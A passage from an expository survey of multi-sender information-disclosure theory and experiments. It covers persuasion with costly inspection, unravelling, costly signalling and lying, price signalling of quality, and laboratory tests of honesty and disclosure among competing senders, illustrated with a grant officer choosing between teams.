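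The teams' commitment is still needed even when she commits to a rule, because if they could only write letters, good and bad teams alike would send whichever letter her rule favoured.

### Paying to look

The officer can also investigate for herself through a site visit, which takes time. How that time affects disclosure depends on whether the teams control what she sees before the visit or during it.

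In *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives*, each of two teams commits to what its advertisement will reveal, and the officer can then pay a cost c to learn a project's exact quality. She must inspect a project before taking it. Her best policy gives each advertised project an *index*, the value of a sure alternative that would make her indifferent about paying to inspect the project. She inspects projects in order of their indices, highest first, and stops when she has found one worth more than any remaining index. She always ends up with the project that has the highest minimum of index and true quality, provided that this minimum is not negative.

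Suppose that both teams draw quality from the same distribution and that its density never falls. Both teams then disclose everything, as they would with free information, if c is no higher than the lowest possible quality. With a higher cost, some projects are not worth a visit even to an officer who knows their quality, so the cost acts like a threshold in the middle of the range. The paper constructs an equilibrium in which the advertisements

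- reveal the worst projects, which never win;
- pool middling projects with better ones, so that the mixture is worth a visit;
- reveal the very best projects, although for some distributions this top region disappears.

It disappears when quality is uniform between 0 and 1. Solving the paper's conditions for that case shows that the teams reveal only projects worth less than c/(2 − c) and pool everything above. When c = 0.2, that threshold is 0.11, and the officer expects 0.445 after paying for her visits, compared with 0.351 if the advertisements were uninformative and 0.469 if they revealed everything. She would expect 0.667 if visits were free, so most of her loss comes from the cost of visiting and a little from the teams' concealment.

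In the model of Ding and colleagues, the teams control what the officer learns from a visit, as a house seller decides what buyers will see at an open house. The officer knows each team's test in advance but has to pay c to see its result. A higher cost makes the teams reveal more. She stops searching as soon as she finds a project whose quality is above the reservation value, which is the index of a project she knows nothing about yet. To give her the highest payoff available at that cost, the teams need to reveal exact quality only for projects below this value. With n teams and quality distribution F, they do so in equilibrium if F^(n−1) curves upwards as far as the reservation value. With free information, it has to curve upwards over the whole range.

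In the earlier example, where quality ran from 0 to 3 with an exponentially falling density, full disclosure took 22 teams. A visiting cost of 0.23 lowers the reservation value to 1, and four teams are then enough. The officer is still better off without the cost. With four teams she expects about 0.95 after costs, compared with 1.62 if information is free, even though the teams would then blur their best projects.

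### Several winners and the worst case

The *price of anarchy* measures how much an officer who changes none of her rules can rely on competition alone to deliver. It is the ratio of her full-information payoff to her payoff in the worst equilibrium. In *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, Banerjee and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most 11 + 5√5, which was rounded up to 22.19 earlier. The limit holds for independent qualities, however many teams apply and however many of them she can fund.

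"At most a constant" means that the loss cannot grow with the number of teams, as it does without evidence. If each of n teams has a good project with probability 1/n, an uninformed officer finds a good one with probability 1/n, and a fully informed officer finds one with probability about 0.63. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 63 with 100 teams and 632 with 1,000. When the teams compete with tests, the ratio in this example stays near 1.26.

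The proof of the lower limit of 4 shows how competition protects the receiver when identical teams care only about winning a single grant.

1. At least one of them wins no more than a tenth of the time. It could switch to a test that passes only the best fifth of its projects.
2. If the best posterior among its rivals were below the average quality of that fifth more than half of the time, the switch would win it more than 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10. In equilibrium no such gain exists, so at least half of the time the best posterior in the field is at least as high as the average of the top fifth.
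3. The top fifth includes the top tenth, and no project is worth less than 0, so its average is at least half that of the top tenth.
4. Even with full information, the officer cannot expect more than the average of the top tenth, because she funds only one team in ten.

She therefore gets at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the full-information payoff. With unequal teams, each team needs its own cut-off instead of the common tenth, and the longer argument accounts for most of the difference between 4 and 22.

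The third step and the final multiplication require that no project has negative value. Banerjee and colleagues show that the ratio can otherwise be arbitrarily large. For example, with the two teams with priors of 0.3, she expects 0.40 in equilibrium and 0.51 under full information. Suppose she has to fund one of them, and subtract 0.39 from the value of every project. The teams care only about winning, so they behave as before, but she now expects 0.01 in equilibrium and 0.12 under full information, a ratio of 12. Subtracting 0.399 instead raises the ratio to 111.

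Letting the receiver refuse does not restore a limit on the ratio of her full-information payoff to her payoff from the contest for one place. With t = 0.5 and priors of 0.03, she gets 0.030 under full information and 0.0018 from the contest, a ratio of about 17. For small priors the ratio is close to 2t(1 − t)/p, so halving p roughly doubles it.

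## Verifiable evidence and costly signals

Now suppose that neither team filed a protocol and that each already knows the result of its pilot study. This is verifiable disclosure, in which a team can withhold its data but not forge them.

### What the officer infers from silence

Take one project whose quality is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, each equally likely. If no team ever showed its data, the officer would rate every project at the average, 0.5. That cannot last:

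1. A team with a project worth 0.75 or 1 gains by showing its data.
2. The projects of silent teams are then worth 0.5 at most and 0.25 on average, so a team with a project worth 0.5 gains by showing its data too.
3. The remaining silent projects are worth 0 or 0.25, which averages 0.125, so a team at 0.25 also speaks up.
4. Only teams with worthless projects stay silent, and the officer rates silence at 0.

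Economists call this *unravelling*, and Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 papers each contain a version of it. It happens because the best silent team is always better than the average silent team, so it gains by disclosing its quality.

With good-or-bad projects there is only one step. If both priors are 0.3, every good team shows its data and the officer recognises the bad teams by their silence. She reaches the ceiling of 0.51, compared with 0.40 when the teams committed to tests. The rival gives each team a reason to show its data, which a lone applicant would not have when t = 0.

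Unravelling requires the officer to know that the team has data. Ronald Dye's 1985 article considers a sender who sometimes has no evidence and cannot prove that he has none. Suppose each team has data with probability 0.8. Of 100 teams, 30 are good, and 24 of those can prove it. The other 76 teams stay silent, including 6 good teams without data, so the officer rates silence at 6/76, or about 0.08. When she chooses between two teams, her choice is good with probability 0.468. Bad teams with data can now pass for teams without any, although they gain little by it.

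### What a rival can correct

The officer must also draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose she is credulous and keeps her estimate of any silent team's project at 0.5. If A's project is worth 0 and B's is worth 0.25, both teams stay silent and she tosses a coin.

Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can make up for a receiver's lack of scepticism when the senders know the same facts and want opposite things. If B can also prove what A's project is worth, B shows that A's project is worthless and wins. Whenever the officer is about to choose the worse project, the other team can change her mind by showing her both qualities, so she needs only to believe the evidence she sees. When each team can document only its own project, neither can supply what the other leaves out, and she has to rely on her own scepticism.

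### Information and people who disagree

Unravelling also stops when messages are costly, and rivals then affect each other in a less obvious way. The explanation starts from a theorem that Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) call "information validates the prior" in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Suppose two people have different priors about how likely something is but agree on how reliable a test of it is. Each then expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to his own prior.

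For example, Anne thinks a technique works with probability 0.2 and Bob with probability 0.5, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time.

- The test would take Bob to 0.8 or 0.2, and Anne expects a positive result with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
- So she expects Bob to end, on average, at 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392, which is closer to her 0.2 than his 0.5 was.

Bob expects the same test to raise Anne's belief from 0.2 to 0.279 on average. With a perfect test, Anne would expect Bob's belief to average 0.2, and Bob would expect Anne's to average 0.5.

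The proof uses the fact that a given test result multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so Bob's posterior is a function of Anne's. This function is concave when Anne is less optimistic than Bob. A more informative test spreads out Anne's posteriors without changing their average, and therefore lowers the function's average value. With more than two possible states, the theorem needs extra conditions on the priors and the tests.

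Two people with different priors expect the result of a test to reduce their disagreement on average, but a particular result can increase it. If their priors are 0.5 and 0.1, a positive result can move them to 0.8 and 0.31, which widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.49.

### When showing or hiding evidence has a price

People who start with the same prior can disagree once one of them has private evidence. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) applies the theorem to several senders who speak about the same fact, such as whether a technique works. Each sender may have his own evidence, which he can show or hide, and the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. A sender's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the receiver's belief.

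If messages are costless, a sender shows any evidence more favourable than what the receiver would infer from his silence. When he is indifferent between showing his evidence and staying silent, his belief is the same as hers would be after silence. He therefore expects a rival's evidence to leave her belief unchanged on average, so he discloses exactly what he would disclose without a rival.

A cost creates disagreement at the margin. Suppose a sender wants the receiver's belief to be high, the sender's own evidence puts the probability at 0.5, and the rival's disclosures are as informative as Anne and Bob's test.

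| | Payoff from showing | Payoff from hiding, alone | Payoff from hiding, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.600 − 0.100 = 0.500 | 0.565 − 0.100 = 0.465 |
| Showing costs 0.1 | 0.500 − 0.100 = 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.435 |

In the first row, the sender risks a fine for hiding evidence. Without a rival, he is indifferent between hiding and disclosing only if his silence leaves the receiver's belief at 0.6, above his own 0.5. He expects a rival's evidence to pull her belief towards 0.5, which makes hiding less attractive, so he discloses more. The pull is stronger the more the rival discloses, so each sender discloses more when the other does.

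In the second row, the sender has to pay to certify his evidence. He is now indifferent between disclosing and staying silent only if his silence leaves the receiver's belief at 0.4, below his own. He expects the rival's evidence to raise her belief towards 0.5 at no cost to him, so he discloses less, and the rival's disclosures substitute for his own. In both cases, the same reasoning applies in reverse to a sender who wants her belief to be low, so the results hold whether the two senders are allies or opponents.

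The cost of falsification works like a fine for hiding evidence. If a forged report raises the receiver's belief from 0.5 to 0.6, a lone sender gains 0.1. If the rival's evidence is still to come, the sender's expected gain falls to 0.065, so a forgery that costs 0.08 is no longer worthwhile. Kartik and colleagues (2019) prove that better outside evidence reduces wasteful falsification, which benefits both the sender and the receiver.

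When showing evidence is costly, an extra sender adds his own evidence but discourages others from showing theirs, and the receiver can end up worse off. Kartik and colleagues give an example with two senders who have opposed interests and a claim that is true with probability 1/2. Each sender has evidence with probability 0.8. That evidence is conclusive with probability 0.3, and otherwise it points the right way with probability 0.7. Showing it costs 0.36. The receiver states a probability that the claim is true, and her loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

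Suppose that the sender who wants the receiver to believe the fact has favourable but inconclusive evidence, so that he believes it with probability 0.7. If he is the only sender, showing the evidence gives him 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34 after the disclosure cost, while hiding it gives him 0.307, so he shows it. Now add an opponent who shows conclusive evidence that the fact is false whenever he has it. When the opponent shows nothing, the receiver thinks the fact is more likely to be true. This raises the first sender's expected payoff from hiding his evidence to 0.341, so he stops showing it. In equilibrium each sender shows only conclusive evidence in his own favour, and the receiver's expected loss rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

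A higher cost can even help the receiver. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent no longer shows even conclusive evidence, because hiding it leaves her belief at only 0.373 on average. The first sender then shows his inconclusive evidence again, and her loss returns to 0.1864.

These differences are small, and the example shows only that harm is possible. When messages are free or hiding is costly, the receiver gains from every extra sender. The argument also assumes that each sender has his own evidence. If opposed senders hold the same evidence and messages are free, each discloses less than he would alone. The receiver knows that the opponent may be hiding evidence that favours the silent sender, so she judges his silence less harshly.

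### Paying to prove one's own quality

The theorem does not apply to the grant contest when A's and B's qualities are independent, because B's evidence cannot change the officer's belief about A. Costs still matter in that contest through the chance of winning.

Suppose that winning is worth 1 and that proving a good project good has a cost. If the rival has proved its project good, proof turns a certain loss into a tie. If not, it turns a tie into a certain win. Either way, proof raises a good team's chance of winning by 1/2. All good teams therefore provide proof if the cost is below 1/2, and the officer gets 0.51, while above 1/2 no team does and she gets 0.30.

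The elaborate application, which costs a good team 0.4 and a bad team 1.2, still separates the two types when there is a rival. Competition makes a less costly signal credible, because the application need only cost a bad team more than 1/2 to deter it from copying, compared with more than 1 for a lone applicant.

Together, the two teams spend an average of 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24 on applications, and the officer gains 0.21. If a good project is worth as much to her as the grant is to a team, the teams spend more on the applications than she gains from them.

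A third team can restore disclosure. When three teams compete and all the good ones prove their quality, proof adds 0.567 to a good team's chance of winning. At a cost of 0.55, the officer gets 0.30 with two teams, which prove nothing, and 0.657 with three, which disclose everything. The gain from proof shrinks in larger fields because several teams are likely to have proof and only one can win. At a cost of 0.4, all good teams prove their quality when there are at most seven teams. With eight or more, only some do in the symmetric equilibrium. The officer's expected payoff peaks at 0.931 with eight teams, is 0.929 with ten, and falls towards 0.925 as the field grows.

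### Prices that reveal quality

Firms can signal quality through price. A high price reduces sales, and each lost sale costs a low-quality firm more because its product is cheaper to make and its margin is larger. A high-quality firm may therefore choose a price that a low-quality firm would not want to copy.

Janssen and Roy (2010), in *Signaling quality through prices in an oligopoly*, study price signalling when firms compete fiercely on price and each knows only its own quality. Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, give the two-firm equilibrium in closed form. Suppose, for example, that each product is good with probability 0.3. A good product is worth 14 to the buyer and costs 4 to make, while a bad one is worth 10 and costs 2. The buyer wants one unit.

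In equilibrium, a high-quality firm charges 10. A low-quality firm picks a price at random between 3.2 and 6, because its rival could undercut a predictable price. The buyer can tell quality from price, and she always prefers the cheaper product when the prices differ. At a price of 6, the low-quality product gives her a surplus of 4, the same as the high-quality product at 10.

A high-quality firm therefore sells only when its rival's product is also good, and then half the time. This is why a low-quality firm has no reason to imitate it:

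- At a price of 6, it sells whenever the rival's product is good, and expects 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2.
- At a price of 10, it sells in half of those cases, and expects 0.15 × (10 − 2) = 1.2.

If the buyer and the firms knew both qualities, a firm with a good product would win the sale from a firm with a bad one at a price of 6, since the second firm could not sell its product for less than 2. Two firms with products of equal quality would charge what their products cost.

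| | Everyone knows both qualities | Prices reveal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit of a high-quality firm | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Expected profit of a low-quality firm | 0 | 1.20 |
| Buyer's expected surplus | 8.18 | 5.96 |
| Total surplus | 9.02 | 8.18 |
| Chance that she buys a good product | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The buyer loses the most when prices reveal quality, and high-quality firms lose too. Low-quality firms gain, because they must earn enough at low prices to have no reason to imitate high-quality firms. The buyer learns both qualities exactly, yet she buys a good product less often than if she had chosen at random, because the bad product is a better deal at its lower price. In the grant contest, more information always led to a better project on average, but this no longer holds when the signal is also the price the buyer pays.

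The result depends on what the buyer would infer from a price that no firm charges in equilibrium. If a high-quality firm cut its price from 10 to 9, she would think its product was low-quality and refuse it. Janssen and Roy defend this belief with a standard refinement, under which the buyer attributes an unexpected price to the type of firm that would gain from it under the wider range of buyer responses. The refinement also selects the most competitive fully revealing equilibrium, and high-quality firms charge even more in the others.

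Adding firms reduces these margins but does not eliminate them. Under the same conditions, the high price with n firms is 2 + 4n/(n − 1), which is 8 with three firms and approaches 6 in a large market, still 2 above the cost of a good product. Janssen and Roy (2010) find that the market power of high-quality firms can persist however many firms there are. In this example, high-quality firms would seldom exercise that power, because they sell only if every product on the market is good.

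Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling*, reach a similar conclusion for two or more firms whose products also differ in ways unrelated to quality, so that each buyer takes some of each. High- and low-quality firms both charge more than they would if buyers knew their qualities, and low-quality firms always earn more. A high-quality firm can also earn more if buyers value the product highly and enough of its rivals are high-quality too. Each firm's higher price encourages its rivals to charge more. A high-quality firm without rivals can only lose from having to signal, because it distorts its own price and gets no such benefit. In a separate paper on two firms, Daughety and Reinganum assume instead that every buyer takes exactly one unit, as in the example above.

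Prices are an expensive way to learn about quality, so a regulator might want firms to state their quality directly and fine those that lie. Janssen and Roy find that moderate fines make matters worse overall. Good firms pay for advertising and charge less, which benefits buyers, but buyers still choose the bad product whenever only one is good, so the advertising is a pure cost to society. Heavy fines correct buyers' choices, but only if truthful advertising is cheap.

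### Lying about a shared fact

Reports that a sender can falsify at a cost fall between messages that cost nothing and evidence that nobody can forge. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studies two opposed senders who know the same fact and whose costs rise the further their reports are from the truth. In some equilibria the receiver always chooses correctly, but only because the receiver believes that a sender who makes an unexpected report has deliberately harmed himself. Only partially revealing equilibria survive Vaccari's robustness tests.

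In a simple symmetric version, both teams know the gap in quality between A's project and B's, and all gaps within a wide range on either side of zero are equally likely. Each team reports a figure for the gap. Winning is worth 1, and a lie of size d costs 2d. If the figures conflict, the officer follows the more extreme one. If A leads by 0.25 or more, B would have to lie by at least 0.5 to overturn the lead, which would cost at least as much as winning is worth, so both teams tell the truth and the officer picks the better project. With a smaller lead g, each team tells the truth with probability 4g and otherwise exaggerates by a random amount. The officer then picks the worse project with probability (1 − 16g²)/2, which is 0.42 for a lead of 0.1 and 0.18 for a lead of 0.2.

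*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* compares this outcome with what a lone sender achieves. If only A reports, then in A's preferred equilibrium it claims a lead of 0.25 whenever the true gap is between −0.25 and 0.25, and the officer funds it every time. When B also reports, the officer's average loss from wrong choices is half as large, and the two teams together spend exactly as much on lying as A did alone. For less symmetric senders, the paper finds that the second sender is sure to help the officer once lying is costly enough for him. He then makes few false claims but still restrains the first sender.

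This comparison depends on which equilibrium the lone sender and the receiver play. A sufficiently sceptical receiver can learn almost everything from one sender, and adding a second may then leave her worse off. Even when she gains, total welfare can fall. If A values winning much more than the receiver loses by a wrong choice, and B cares little about the outcome, A's exaggeration can raise A's payoff by more than it lowers everyone else's combined, so reducing it can lower total welfare.

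## What laboratory experiments found

Economists have tested some of these predictions by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play the senders and the receiver. The experiment closest to the i.i.d. case is by Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues, who tested their own condition for honest cheap talk. As in their model, the receiver and the winning sender each earn the value of the winning project, and the receiver can reject every project and wait for new ones. In the experiment, she can do this up to twenty times. Senders can send only "High" or "Low".

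### Honesty when senders can try again

In the first experiment, 277 people at Florida State University played this game once, in 87 groups. A high project always paid $10. In the baseline treatment, two senders competed, a low project paid $2, and one project in ten was high. The other five treatments each changed one of these features. The last column shows how many senders with a low project admitted it, as implied by the paper's regressions.

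| Treatment | Value of a low project | Honesty is an equilibrium up to | Senders who admitted a low project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $2.00 | $4.74 | 85% |
| 25% of projects high | $2.00 | $4.29 | 51% |
| 40% of projects high | $2.00 | $3.75 | 65% |
| Better low projects | $3.50 | $4.74 | 74% |
| Much better low projects | $5.00 | $4.74 | 51% |
| Three senders | $2.00 | $2.99 | 72% |

Honesty varied by degrees. If people played the honest equilibrium wherever it exists, the last column would show 100% in every row except the fifth, where it would show 0%. Honesty fell when high projects became more common, when low projects paid more and when a third sender joined, as the theory suggests it should if a weaker incentive to be honest produces more lies. But the size of the incentive predicted the size of the response poorly. Senders lied as often in the second row, which was well within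 the range where the honest equilibrium exists, as in the fifth, which was outside it.

In the second experiment, 219 people, 154 of them senders, played the game ten times with new partners each time. Most of the effects grew. The table shows the change in the share of honest senders, in percentage points.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| High projects rise from 10% to 40% | −20 | −33 |
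| Third sender, low project worth $2 | −13 | −21 |
| Third sender, low project worth $3.50 | +7 | −24 |
| Low project worth $3.50 instead of $2, two senders | −12 | weak fall |

The +7 is hard to interpret because the paper's list of treatments for the first experiment doesn't include three senders with a $3.50 project. The weak fall in the last row is also uncertain, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance 11% of the time.

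The second experiment gives a sharper test of the equilibrium condition. When a low project is worth $2, adding a third sender weakens the incentive to be honest, but honesty remains an equilibrium. When it is worth $3.50, adding a third sender eliminates the honest equilibrium. Honesty fell by about the same amount in both cases, so the condition seems to indicate how strongly senders are tempted to lie more than whether honesty will collapse.

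In the first round, senders were about as honest as in the first experiment. They became slightly less honest over the ten rounds, so practice did not bring people closer to the honest equilibrium.

### What the receivers made of it

Receivers can do better with less honest senders if those senders have more good projects. In the baseline, 90% of projects were low, and 85% of senders with a low project admitted it. Assuming every sender with a high project said so, a report of "High" was true only 43% of the time. When 40% of projects were high, only 65% of senders with a low project admitted it, but under the same assumption a report of "High" was true 66% of the time. However, honesty and project quality did move together when the number of senders changed, and receivers accepted fewer falsely promoted projects from two senders than from three.

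In equilibrium, the receiver accepts the first report of "High". Receivers did so in 52% of cases in the first experiment and 58% in the second. Another 25% and 20% of receivers, respectively, rejected everything for at least one round before accepting such a report. A further 14% and 11% watched for several rounds, then accepted a project from a sender who had sometimes said "Low" rather than from one who had always said "High". This makes sense because the receiver loses only time by rejecting in this game, and an honest sender in the baseline would say "High" twice in a row only 1% of the time.

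### Beliefs about rivals

A sender who admits to a low project gains only if his rivals admit to theirs, so his best choice depends on how honest he expects them to be. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues calculate the break-even point from a second equilibrium, in which senders with low projects sometimes lie. In the baseline, honesty is the better choice if a sender expects a rival with a low project to admit it at least 79% of the time. With three senders, the threshold is 94%.

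In the treatments where honesty was an equilibrium, senders held beliefs that made lying the better choice in about 64% of their decisions. Many of these senders told the truth anyway, though less often than those whose beliefs favoured honesty, who did so more than 70% of the time. Senders whose beliefs favoured lying also reacted much more strongly to a third sender or a more valuable low project, while those whose beliefs favoured honesty barely changed their behaviour. In every round of the second experiment, senders on average expected less honesty from others than they met.

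Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that people may be honest in return when they expect honesty from others, or that they may dislike lying. How far beliefs cause behaviour can't be determined from the data. In the first experiment, senders stated their beliefs after sending their messages, so a sender who had just lied had a reason to say that everyone else was lying too.

### A single round of talk

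In theory, talk gives the receiver no information if senders care only about winning and there is no second round. In *What makes communication informative?*, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal tested this prediction with 225 people in Istanbul. The two senders' qualities were different multiples of 5 between 0 and 50. A receiver earned the quality of the sender she chose, and a sender earned 50 if she chose him and nothing otherwise. Both senders knew both qualities, unlike the grant applicants, but this does not change the prediction.

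| How the senders communicated | Receiver chose the better sender |
|---|---|
| One number each | 49.6% |
| One written message each, up to 500 characters | 49.6% |
| Separate two-way chats with the receiver, 210 seconds | 64.0% |

With one-way messages, receivers did no better than a coin toss, as predicted. Individual messages carried some information, because better senders mostly told the truth while worse ones overstated their own quality and understated their rival's, but the receiver could not tell which kind of sender had written a message.

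Two-way conversation did help, which the theory doesn't predict. Receivers could ask follow-up questions and confront one sender with what the other had said. In every treatment, receivers chose well when the senders' claims were precise and agreed on who was better, and this happened more often in chats. The participants played only five rounds and got no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether senders would learn to lie better under questioning. Still, an officer who interviews applicants may learn something she could not learn from their letters.

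### Competition and inflated claims

Rivalry can also change how much senders exaggerate. In the market studied in *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2023), a seller knows whether his product is high or low quality, and low quality is more likely. Selling a high-quality product pays the seller and the buyer 10 each, while selling a low-quality one pays the seller 21 and the buyer 0. If there is no sale, each gets 5. The experimenters charged some sellers for lying or for misleading the buyer, and some buyers for being misled, to imitate guilt and disappointment.

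With these charges, lone sellers with low-quality products lied less than without them. When the experimenters added a second seller, lying rose again, buyers bought more often but got worse products, and both sides earned less. Sellers lied more when they saw others lying. Buyers interpreted the messages as if competition had changed nothing, even though each participant got feedback from 100 simulated rounds.

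Receivers also made the adjustment in *Communication in context*, an experiment by Casella, Kartik and colleagues. A sender makes a non-binding offer of a share of $10. The receiver then either takes $2 or plays with the sender, who divides the $10 between them. The average offer in the first laboratory round was $4.80 with one sender and $5.60 with two. The rise was smaller in an online version with about a thousand participants. But senders transferred about the same amounts with two senders as with one, and receivers expected about the same amounts.

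Their explanation is that some senders always keep their word and others always give nothing. A lone honest sender has no reason to offer more than $5 if that is sure to be accepted. With a rival, an offer of $5 may lose to one of $6, so some honest senders offer $6 and the dishonest ones copy them. In the laboratory and online, more than half of the lone senders who offered $6 then gave nothing, compared with fewer than a fifth of those with a rival, although few lone senders offered that much.

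This game resembles the grant contest less than the market in *Trust Me* does, because the sender has no quality to report. He decides how generous to be after the receiver has chosen him. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether receivers see through inflated claims, perhaps partly because the claims were about different things.

### Evidence that senders can withhold

If unravelling holds, a sender who can prove his quality will do so unless it is the lowest possible, with or without a rival. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested this with 173 people in Nottingham. Each sender independently drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. He could show it or stay silent, but not misreport it. The receiver guessed any number she didn't see, and the sender earned more the higher her guess. With two senders, she also named the one she preferred,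 who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid.

| Sender's number | Disclosed, one sender | Disclosed, two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Most of the gain from competition came in the middle of the range, where the unravelling argument takes several steps. The average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62, still above the equilibrium value of 1. Receivers were no more sceptical about silence when there were two senders, but they earned more because they had to guess less often.

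These qualities are i.i.d., so the experiment is close to the grant contest with verifiable evidence, apart from the 25% chance that the less preferred sender still gets paid. Its results agree with other work. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann review laboratory studies of unravelling and find that it is generally incomplete, as senders also conceal information that is better than the worst possible. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, also find that competing sellers disclose more. Their buyers bid sceptically, but not enough to allow fully for selective reporting.

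### Rivals who know the same fact

When two senders know the same facts, theory often predicts that the receiver can learn everything by comparing their reports. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested this using messages that cost nothing to send, about a fact with more than one dimension. Senders revealed everything in some settings, but receivers usually got only partial information, and many senders exaggerated.

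In the experiment in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), adding a second sender did not help the receiver, even though lying was costly. Both senders see a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to 0. The receiver earns more for correctly guessing whether it is positive or negative, and each sender wants her to guess a particular sign. A sender pays in proportion to the distance between his report and the truth. In one treatment only the first sender reports, and in the other both do.

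In the laboratory, adding a second sender did not improve receivers' decisions. Each of the two senders spent about as much on lies as a lone sender did, so total spending roughly doubled, but each changed the receiver's mind much less often. Receivers sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little. In the symmetric model of costly lying, by contrast, a second sender halves the receiver's loss without raising total spending on lies.

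This doesn't refute the model, because its comparison held only for one choice of equilibrium. The experimental game also has equilibria in which the receiver learns all she needs whether there is one sender or two.

### Tests that senders commit to

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports an experiment with 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer draws a ball from a box of 3 red and 7 blue balls, and the receiver earns money for guessing its colour correctly. A lone sender wants her to guess red. Before anyone knows the colour, he chooses between a test that is always right, no test, and a noisy test that reports 20% of blue balls as red. After a red result from the noisy test, the ball is red with probability 0.68, so she should guess red. The noisy test gives a red result 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the perfect test.

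Lone senders behaved much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. They chose the noisy test 66% of the time, and receivers guessed red after 86% of its red results.

In the other treatment, a second sender who wants the receiver to guess blue sees the first result and then chooses his own test. His noisy test wrongly reports 20% of red balls as blue. If everyone responded optimally, the first sender would earn an average of 60 points from the perfect test and 48 from the noisy one, so the first sender should disclose everything.

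| First sender's choice | No rival | With a rival | Predicted with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| Noisy test | 66% | 48% | 0% |
| No test | 9% | 17% | 0% |

First senders kept using the noisy test because second senders and receivers made mistakes. After the first sender's noisy test gave a red result, the second sender ran no test 14% of the time. When two noisy tests conflicted, blue was the better guess, but receivers guessed red 23% of the time. Given these mistakes, first senders earned about the same from the noisy test as from the perfect one.

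Competition still helped the receiver, who guessed correctly 93% of the time instead of 86%. About three quarters of the extra information came from the second sender's own tests, and the rest from a change in the first sender's behaviour. If the analysis leaves out first senders who often chose no test and may not have understood the game, the split is about even.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* describes another experiment, in which senders can pay for a more accurate message and the receiver sees how accurate it is. Senders with competitors chose much higher accuracy. Choosing an accuracy that the receiver can see is a kind of commitment, but unlike the informative tests in the grant contest, it isn't free.

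### Predictions without a test

In Wu and Ye's experiment, the senders want the receiver to make opposite guesses about one ball, and theory predicts full disclosure. Theory predicts only partial disclosure by two grant applicants with independent projects, but no experiment seems to have tested this, including whether two senders with priors of 0.3 spread the receiver's belief about each of them evenly between 0 and 0.6, or whether adding a third sender makes their tests more informative.

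The other experiments also leave much of the theory untested. None of them gives senders different priors, makes their separate qualities correlated, or varies the acceptance threshold or the number of places. They had at most three competing senders. They also do not test the alternating letters of Li and colleagues, in which senders partly share the receiver's interests.

An experiment on the committed case would have to look closely at how receivers choose. The argument that an uninformative test loses assumed that an officer who rates one project at 0.30 and the other at 0.31 always funds the second. But Wu and Ye report that in a single-sender experiment by Fréchette and two co-authors, receivers' choices changed gradually as the evidence got stronger. If an officer's chance of funding a project rose in exact proportion to its lead over the rival, every test would give a team the same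 chance of winning, because no test can change the team's average posterior. The teams would then have no reason to tell her anything.
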